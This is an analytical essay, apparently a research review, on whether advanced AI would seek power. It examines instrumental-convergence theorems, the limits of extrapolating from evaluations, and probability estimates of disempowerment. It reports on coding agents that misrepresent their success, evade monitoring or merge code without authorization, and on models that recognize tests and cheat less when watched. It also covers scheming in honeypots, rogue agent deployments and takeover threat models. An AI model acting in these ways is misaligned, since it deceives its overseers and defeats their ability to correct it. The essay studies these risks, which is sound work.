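Krakovna and Kramar address the complaint that the earlier theorems ignore training, but only by assuming that training has no bearing on the new situation. They require that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it met in training. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

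CoinRun counts against the random draw. When the coin moved, the agent still ran to the end of the level, as it always had, rather than doing something arbitrary. Its training carried over, though not in the way the developers wanted. Similarly, an agent that had accepted shutdown in many different settings might keep accepting it in new ones, or it might have learned something narrower. We can't determine which by counting the goals compatible with its training, because the answer depends on how learning generalizes.

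### More choices, but not necessarily more power

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent would have random desires, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. If the desires favor no possible world in advance, and are independent from one world to the next, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. In the shutdown example, staying on is better for three quarters of the possible goals only because the agent can later choose among A, B and C. If chance picked the outcome instead, staying on would be better for only half of them.

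Gallow finds biases toward acts that leave more choices for later, toward leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, toward keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, however, that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

A bias toward actions that leave more choices for later can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and get the same offer again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

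*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a reason to think that survival usually keeps more options open. A surviving agent could get roughly the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing, and it can usually do other things as well. Gallow's game is unusual because the safe option also ends the agent's choices. When shutdown ends them instead, the bias favors staying on.

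Gallow's point that avoiding shutdown can reduce the agent's reward is harder to answer. Suppose the four rewards in the example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.25, the share of goals that favor staying on falls from 75% to about 50%. If it is 0.5, the share falls to about 27%.

Some people reply that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes knowledge of its desires. This objection seems right about distaste for the work involved, but less so about the risk of failure, which should fall as ability rises. Even a modest chance of power-seeking could still be alarming. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would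 be more than enough to worry about.

### When power can be ranked

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. His agents maximize expected utility, the average value of an outcome weighted by its probability. Their goals are random in that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment of utilities is. Every range of goals is possible, but the agents are almost never indifferent to everything. He compares four ways one position could give an agent more power than another.

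| The more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, once the outcomes are relabeled | At least as likely to choose it |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction, once the outcomes are relabeled | More likely to choose it than the other |

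So power is a convergent goal in several reasonable senses. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do.

His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upward. Suppose there are four. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so it prefers the second. Someone who doesn't know how many outcomes the agent likes can't predict which position it will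 choose.

Tarsney thinks this problem is smaller for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would serve almost any goal. Where an agent has many rivals, seeking power is dangerous and means giving up such things as a quiet private life, so convergence may be of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

The theory is therefore most informative about systems that could probably take over. Whether any system will be able to do so is a large part of the untested disempowerment step. If an analyst predicts power-seeking by assuming near-absolute power, that prediction is not evidence that a takeover would succeed.

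### Counting outcomes and learning values

Thorstad objects to predicting behavior by counting outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state, Off, with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland supplies ten outcomes in place of Off, only three of the thirteen outcomes come from staying on, and the share of assignments that favor staying on drops to 23%. Either engineers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless states, or the number of outcomes is a poor guide to behavior.

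A defender could say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as one outcome. Thorstad has some sympathy for this, but it requires knowing which differences the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to hold without that knowledge. Tarsney's idea of power as inclusion offers a better defense. An agent that stays on can also count sheep, so if it doesn't care how it came to be counting them, staying on gives it every outcome available in Dreamland, plus others. The agent is then still more likely to stay on, but the figure of three quarters no longer follows.

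Thorstad also objects that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime. He expects the same of a superintelligent system with a reasonable capacity to learn values.

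The theorems are easier to defend as a way to express uncertainty about a system's goals. If developers cannot tell which of many goals a system has learned, the share of those goals that avoiding shutdown would serve is a fair first estimate of how likely the system is to have such a goal. The argument then depends on how much developers know about which goals their training methods produce.

Thorstad thinks language models understand morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against stories in which a machine ruins the world by taking an instruction literally.

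It is weaker evidence about what such a system would do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* argues that a misaligned system would behave well in training as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior, and that the resulting rewards would reinforce its misaligned goals. If so, aligned and misaligned systems would both give the right answer about tumors. But this reply assumes the system already has misaligned goals, so it can't show how likely such goals are to arise.

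In his 2024 paper, Thorstad raises a related complaint, which he calls the wise fool problem: the models use mathematics that he considers too simple even for human thought to describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly addresses this complaint, because it doesn't require the agent to maximize a reward. It still requires that rearranging the inputs would redirect the agent's choices, and a system with firmly held values might not meet that condition.

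### How much power, and with what success

Even if every assumption holds and three quarters of goals favor staying on, the example does not distinguish an agent that stays on by asking its operators to wait until it has saved a file from one that does so by taking control of every computer that could be used against it. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Turner and colleagues suggest that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture.

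The theorems also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is different from power over people. A system could gain more of this ability with its developers' full approval and use it for a goal like saving whales. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, which is the situation people worry about with AI, but he leaves the exact conditions to future work.

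The example also assumes that the agent always gets the outcome it chooses. If an attempt to stay on instead works one time in ten, and failure leads only to the shutdown that would have happened anyway, the agent loses nothing by trying. It still tries under 75% of assignments, but it stays on in only 7.5% of cases. If failure instead brings the worst possible outcome, and rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent tries under only 7.5% of assignments and stays on in fewer than 1% of cases.

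Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation still to be done is of this kind, where an agent has a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed. It would need a realistic distribution of goals and an estimate of the drawbacks and risks of seeking power over humanity, and the theorems provide neither.

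## What do tests on today's systems say about far more capable ones?

Unlike the theorems, tests record what real models do. But forecasting from them means extrapolating from the runs evaluators watched to the much larger number after release, and from the tested model to a far more capable one. Statistics can limit the error in going from few runs to many, provided real use resembles the test, but no such limit exists for going from a weaker model to a stronger one.

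### A thousand clean runs

Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 tasks on which it could misuse a password, and it never does. If the runs are independent and the model's true failure rate is p per run, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be less than 5% likely, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound.

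The true rate may well be zero, but if customers run the model ten million times, the bound still allows up to 30,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten million runs would take about 30 million clean test runs, three times the use that evaluators are trying to predict. A company could notice thousands of misused passwords and fix the problem, but if a single failure would be irreversible, no practical number of test runs can rule it out.

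The bound also holds only for the kind of task tested, and customers will use the system for other kinds. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent severely misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it severely evaded monitoring. Some agents merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

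If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, the chance that 1,000 independent runs will all be clean is about two in a billion. So if a model passes a test of that size and then misbehaves in 2% of real uses, bad luck is very unlikely to be the explanation. The developers should conclude that the test did not resemble real use.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluators can make their tasks more varied and more like their customers' work, but keeping a model from detecting that it is in a test is harder.

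*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The models judged 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

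Those figures depend somewhat on the comparison material. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use than those from other models, and Li and colleagues found that this effect could change the ranking. They also measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

The ability depends on training as well as size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) added only about 0.07 to the same kind of score. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The best of these models reached 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819.

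Models also seem to recognize some kinds of test more easily than others. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a research note from the evaluator METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a temptation planted by evaluators. This is a problem because a model that recognizes only the alignment tests could change its behavior on them and still show its full ability on the capability tests.

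Recognizing a test matters if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper on honeypots in real codebases, finds that recognition usually suppresses scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals), though some models schemed even when they recognized the test.

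A small experiment from November 2026 suggests how much a model's behavior could change when it is told it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment measured agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one obvious honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its good behavior on honeypots didn't extend to all tasks.

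If those rates are right, evaluators who ran Fable 5.2 on that task 1,000 times with the extra line would see about 70 cases of cheating and estimate a rate between roughly 5% and 9%. More runs would narrow that range but not bring it closer to 34%, because every run would still include the extra line.

Companies' own reports describe the problem too. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the model's explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. They regard such figures as a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to a 2026 Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognize the evaluation.

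Researchers with access to a model's internals have a partial remedy, but outside evaluators often lack that access. In another study in the same review, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. However, they already knew what the hidden behavior was because they had trained it into the model.

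### Why more runs don't cover a stronger model

Suppose developers have tested five generations of a model, each 1,000 times, and never seen it seek power. One forecaster expects every later generation to be just as safe. Another expects models to behave well until they are capable enough for a takeover to be realistic. This forecaster thinks the seventh generation will be the first to reach that point and will attempt a takeover half the time.

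Both forecasters predicted five clean results, so the results give no reason to favor either of them. Someone who put the odds at four to one for the first forecaster before the tests should keep them there afterward. Even a million runs per generation would not change the odds, because the forecasters disagree only about a model that nobody has run.

The tests do rule out some other views, such as the prediction that failures would occur in 1% of runs in the first generation and double with each generation after that. Clean results should therefore make people less worried about kinds of misalignment that would show up early and grow steadily, but they have no bearing on kinds that appear only above some level of capability.

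Extrapolating to a larger or stronger system can work. Shipbuilders tow small hulls through tanks and use the results to predict the drag on full-size ships, because they know how drag changes with size and speed. An AI forecaster would need a similarly well-supported rule for how misaligned behavior changes with capability. The rule would also have to keep holding after an AI system first becomes able to take over.

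### Before and after a takeover is possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this is where such a rule is likely to fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish the time before AI could take over from the time after. Developers can try their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, when nobody would be able to correct a failure.

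This argument resembles Carlsmith's "first critical try", but it depends more on the change in conditions. Between the period when misbehavior would fail and the period when it could succeed, the system becomes more capable and its situation changes. A system that behaved well because misbehavior would have failed no longer has that reason. Evaluators can't easily test for this in advance, because a fake opportunity to take over has to fool a system clever enough to use a real one, and such a system might be very good at recognizing tests.

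The opposing case is that capability rises in small steps. On this view, developers build many models between a harmless chatbot and a system that could defeat humanity, and they learn from each one's failures before building the next. The last model that couldn't take over would be nearly the same as the first that could, so methods that worked on one would probably work on the other.

Current systems offer some support for this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. This is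 an intermediate stage of the kind the gradual view predicts. So is the later multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which METR examines in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Gradual increases in capability help only if dangerous systems reveal themselves early. Suppose a power-seeking system tries to take power as soon as it has a 10% chance of success. Nine times out of ten it fails, and people get a very clear warning. If it waits until its chance is 90%, they get a warning only one time in ten, even if capability rises just as gradually.

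METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. One would expect this if the agents had no such ambitions, but also if they had them and were waiting to act. METR also found the agents much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries than at engineering. An agent that is bad at all three is unlikely to be waiting skillfully, so for these models the explanation that they have no such ambitions is considerably better. That conclusion will become less secure as models improve at those skills.

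The gradual view also depends on developers having enough time between steps to find failures, understand them and change how they train the next model. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months of its assessment.

### Are larger models' failures more consistent?

A rule for extrapolating misaligned behavior would have to come from studies that vary a model's capability or the difficulty of its tasks and measure what changes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) did this for how consistent AI failures are. A system would have to pursue a misaligned goal steadily over a long series of actions to take over. If capable systems fail erratically instead, takeover is less likely and accidents are the larger concern.

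They split a model's error into two parts:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

If a model answers the same question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias. If its answers scatter, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, for perfectly consistent mistakes, to 1, for mistakes with no consistent direction.

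The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

| What changed | What happened to error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose across the tasks and frontier models they measured |
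| Larger Qwen3 models, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Larger models trained to imitate a simple optimizer | Rose |
| A larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly for most models |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |

The best-supported result is that longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, and the longer ones were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, which matters because harder questions tend to need more reasoning.

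In the optimizer experiment, researchers trained models of different sizes to reproduce the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Such accidents would not satisfy Carlsmith's power-seeking premise, which requires the damage to come from a system's objectives. If the finding held for much stronger systems, it would be a reason to lower the probability of that premise and of disempowerment.

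It is a modest reason, though, because error-incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's error is 40 units, half from bias and half from variance, and a larger model's is 10 units, with 2.5 from bias and 7.5 from variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, but the larger model has less bias and less variance. It might carry out a long plan better than the smaller one, even though a greater share of its mistakes is random.

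Nearly all the tasks also had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, which is the case people fear most, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue the wrong target more accurately. Averaging could also make behavior more consistent. When they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is usually impractical for actions in the world, which people often can't undo and repeat. The largest Qwen3 model they tested had 32 billion parameters, and none of the models in the study is close to the best available now.

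*AutoHoney* tested how the task affects scheming by giving models conflicting goals, through instructions or planted documents, and setting honeypots in four production codebases. Scheming depended strongly on whether the model had such a goal, how serious a threat it faced and how broad its task was. Urgency made little difference, and even a pointless goal like promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming.

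The effect of a task's breadth could matter for stronger models, since people give broader tasks to more capable systems. But the researchers supplied the goals, so they tested what models do once they have a conflicting goal, not how often training creates one. A forecaster would need to estimate both for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Capability trends can break

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how misbehavior depends on capability would still have to estimate how capable the next systems will be. Forecasters usually do this by extending a trend, and a series of measurements that OpenAI released in November 2026 illustrates the risk.

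The measurements concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of showing a model the words "I really like" and checking what probability it assigned to the correct next word, "chocolate". The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability over every word. A lower loss means better predictions. A correct word given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, while one given 90% adds 0.11.

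In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Someone who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have had more than three years of data supporting the forecast and still been badly wrong within months.

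Nobody is sure what caused the break. In a LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports his concern and doubts it, but notes that the sample of code was small. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

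If gw is right, the break is a less alarming sign of what comes next, because a company can use up a backlog only once. It is still a problem for forecasters, because the old trend reflected difficulties inside one company, and outsiders couldn't tell from the trend when those would end.

Loss and capability can also diverge. Techkoll reports that two indexes combining many capability tests show no break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that this skill raises index scores but is not measured by loss. Earlier, capability had risen with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training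 that rewards successful behavior.

Capability indexes have also had breaks in trend. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, finds that the rate of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of its four measures, possibly because that test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Whether a forecaster sees a break can therefore depend on which measure they choose.

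None of these measures gives the probability that a model will seek power. Yudkowsky said about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Predicting a model's aims from its loss would be even harder, because developers can at least measure capabilities fairly directly once the model exists.

One response is to keep the steps small deliberately. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that released OpenAI's data, proposes using loss to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would give developers time to learn from each generation. Without such limits, the gradual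 view depends on the assumption that they will have that time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have let OpenAI go from GPT-4o to o3 without stopping.

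## How do analysts put a number on a step nobody can test?

Nobody has measured how often harmful power-seeking grows into disempowerment, but analysts still publish probabilities for it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews how researchers arrive at figures like these. It rates ten methods on rigor, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and practical usefulness, and every method scores low on at least one of these. Of the 66 sources it examines, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

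| Method | What goes in | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct credence | Whatever the person knows | The whole number |
| Premise chain | A list of steps, with a conditional credence for each | The choice of steps and every untested credence |
| Survival stories | A list of ways humanity could survive, with the chance that each works if the earlier ones fail | The list and every chance on it |
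| Past cases | Records of earlier events | Which events count as similar |
| Distributions | A range of values for each step | The ranges, the links between steps and the choice of average |
| Pooled opinion | Credences from several people | Whom to ask and how to combine the answers |

Analysts often use one method inside another. For example, a premise chain needs a credence for every step, and analysts usually give an untested step a direct credence.

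### Where Carlsmith's 40% came from

Anyone can state their own probability for a step in a minute. Beard and colleagues rated individual opinion high for ease of use but very low for handling uncertainty. They note that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but that few people who had published such estimates reported having had any training.

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is a direct credence, though he spent much more than a minute thinking about it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* discusses at length whether people could correct the problem, with considerations on both sides.

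| Subject | Reasons to expect containment | Reasons to expect disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them | Stronger systems hide better, and penalizing lies may teach a system to tell only undetectable ones |
| Opposition | Defenders will have AI tools, and misaligned systems may compete with one another | Misaligned systems may cooperate, and copies of one system may coordinate better than people |
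| Resources | Chip factories and laboratories cost a lot and are hard to hide | Automated factories and weapons would be easier to take over than ones that need human workers |
| Politics | Countries cut back nuclear power after accidents and have avoided human cloning | Scientists began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, and it is still getting worse |
| Speed | Gradual progress gives people time to learn from failures | Rapid progress gives them little time and makes a short lead more valuable |
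| Compromise | People might share power with AI systems they cannot remove | Systems with long-term goals would have reason to keep seeking more |

His explanation of the number takes one short paragraph. He writes that a trillion dollars of damage is very far from complete disempowerment, which wouldn't necessarily follow, especially if AI improves slowly. But he adds that a world that has already suffered that much damage from misaligned systems is in a dire position and might not recover. This reasoning supports a figure somewhere in the middle, but it doesn't favor 40% over 20%.

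Giving each consideration a weight would fill the gap. Someone who starts at even odds would put the chance that containment fails at 40% if they think the considerations together favor containment by 3 to 2, and at 20% if they think the ratio is 4 to 1. Carlsmith gives no weights, so two readers could accept everything in the table and still disagree by a factor of two. Beard and colleagues describe a method called evidential reasoning, in which people state how much each piece of evidence should change their beliefs, but found no good example of it in research on existential risk.

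Carlsmith checked his numbers by redoing the argument with three premises. He gave the last premise, which covers everything from the release of misaligned systems to catastrophe, 20%, close to the 25% that the corresponding steps of the longer version imply. This tests the combined figure but not how he divided it among the steps, because 65% for power-seeking and 40% for disempowerment have the same product as 52% and 50%.

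He also had two general doubts. The whole story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts "hazily" in his credences, so the 40% reflects them to an unknown degree. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

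Carlsmith gives numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" is even less informative. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a document sent to people reviewing his report, likewise asks for "rough subjective probabilities" to get a loose sense of their views. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts such forecasts as an academic activity but objects to governments using them to justify burdensome measures, such as restricting the open release of AI models. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends that analysts also express uncertainty in ways other than probability. Numbers like Carlsmith's are most useful for showing which step two people disagree about and by how much.

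### Do long chains push the total down?

Multiplying many probabilities gives a low total even when each one is fairly high.

| Credence in each step | Total for three steps | Total for six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

The "multiple-stage fallacy" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and trusting the low product. Soares suspects Carlsmith of it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, so the total for n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

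Soares's own quick credences for the six steps were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He gave the disempowerment step 95%, while Carlsmith gave it 40%. With the three-step version he got 77%, and he took the difference as a sign that he had partly committed the fallacy himself.

Soares thinks people rarely account fully for the earlier steps when they choose a credence for each step, because they overlook a cause the steps may share. Suppose people are equally likely to handle AI badly or well, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of coming true if they handle it badly and a 10% chance if they handle it well. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But if the first step comes true, people are probably handling AI badly, so the chance of the second rises to 82%, and if that comes true too, the chance of the third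 rises to 89%. The correct chance that all six come true is about 27%.

Carlsmith knew of the problem when he wrote his report, and he replied to Soares in notes published with the comments. He argues that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. Treating such a prediction as one step would hide how unlikely it is. If several steps share a cause, he would rather make that cause a premise. He thinks the argument needs at least three steps: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He doubts that these all rise and fall together, since the technical difficulty of alignment has little to do with how well society responds.

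There are reasons to adjust the credence for the disempowerment step in both directions. The 40% assumes that the earlier damage has already happened. If nobody prevented it, people are probably handling AI badly, which should raise the credence. But disempowerment is a far larger outcome than that damage, so Carlsmith's drop from 65% to 40% between the two steps isn't necessarily a mistake. Soares gives a good reason to check whether the 40% fully accounts for the earlier failures, but we can't work out the corrected figure from the number of steps.

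General caution can also lower the final estimate in a long chain more than the analyst intends. Someone who reduces each of six credences by a tenth of its value, because long-range forecasts usually go wrong, cuts their product by 47%.

Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of survival and got the matching answer, a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares objects that this is the same calculation turned around, because humanity still survives if any one step fails. He suggests also listing things that must all go right for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that none of the three is necessary, since a mediocre research community might still solve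 an easy problem. The estimated risk can therefore come out too high if analysts list requirements for survival, or too low if they list requirements for disaster.

A reviewer of Carlsmith's report complained that it leads readers to think about how a catastrophe would happen, when they should also ask how the world could reach a state where one is very unlikely. Board game players often plan this way, aiming for a position from which they will probably win. The second question matters most when many developers can build dangerous systems. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of never releasing a system that would disempower humanity, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them ever does is only 36%. A reader who pictures one developer and one system could miss this. Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions,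 such as whether people would misuse aligned AI. But he agreed that it is important to reach a state where nobody releases systems that would disempower humanity.

### Listing the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such AI. With alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. With oversight, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

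They treat the four stories as layers of protection and ask how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have failed:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three)

If each of four layers has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. As with a chain of premises, the probabilities are multiplied, so adding layers lowers the total. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the approach as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save it. This shifts the burden of explanation to anyone who thinks the danger is negligible, since they have to say which layers will hold.

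Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in these stories. Whether it would depends on what counts as significant. A risk estimate of 1% requires about 68% confidence in each layer, and an estimate of 0.1% requires about 82%. Neither figure sounds extreme, but for oversight, that confidence has to apply to extremely powerful systems with hostile goals, after every other protection has failed.

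Oversight also has to hold for a long time, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. Their definition of doom includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI systems rule while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith would count such a world as disempowerment if it were permanent. His 5% by 2070 and the 6.25% above therefore describe different outcomes over different periods. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum (2020) argues more generally that such probabilities must account for how severe the outcome is.

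The result also depends on whether the success of one layer depends on another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, notes that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of the 50% chance that oversight works depends on such methods, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the total rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If a third of that 50% chance depends on aligned AI, a third on a research ban and a third on neither, the total is about 10.4%.

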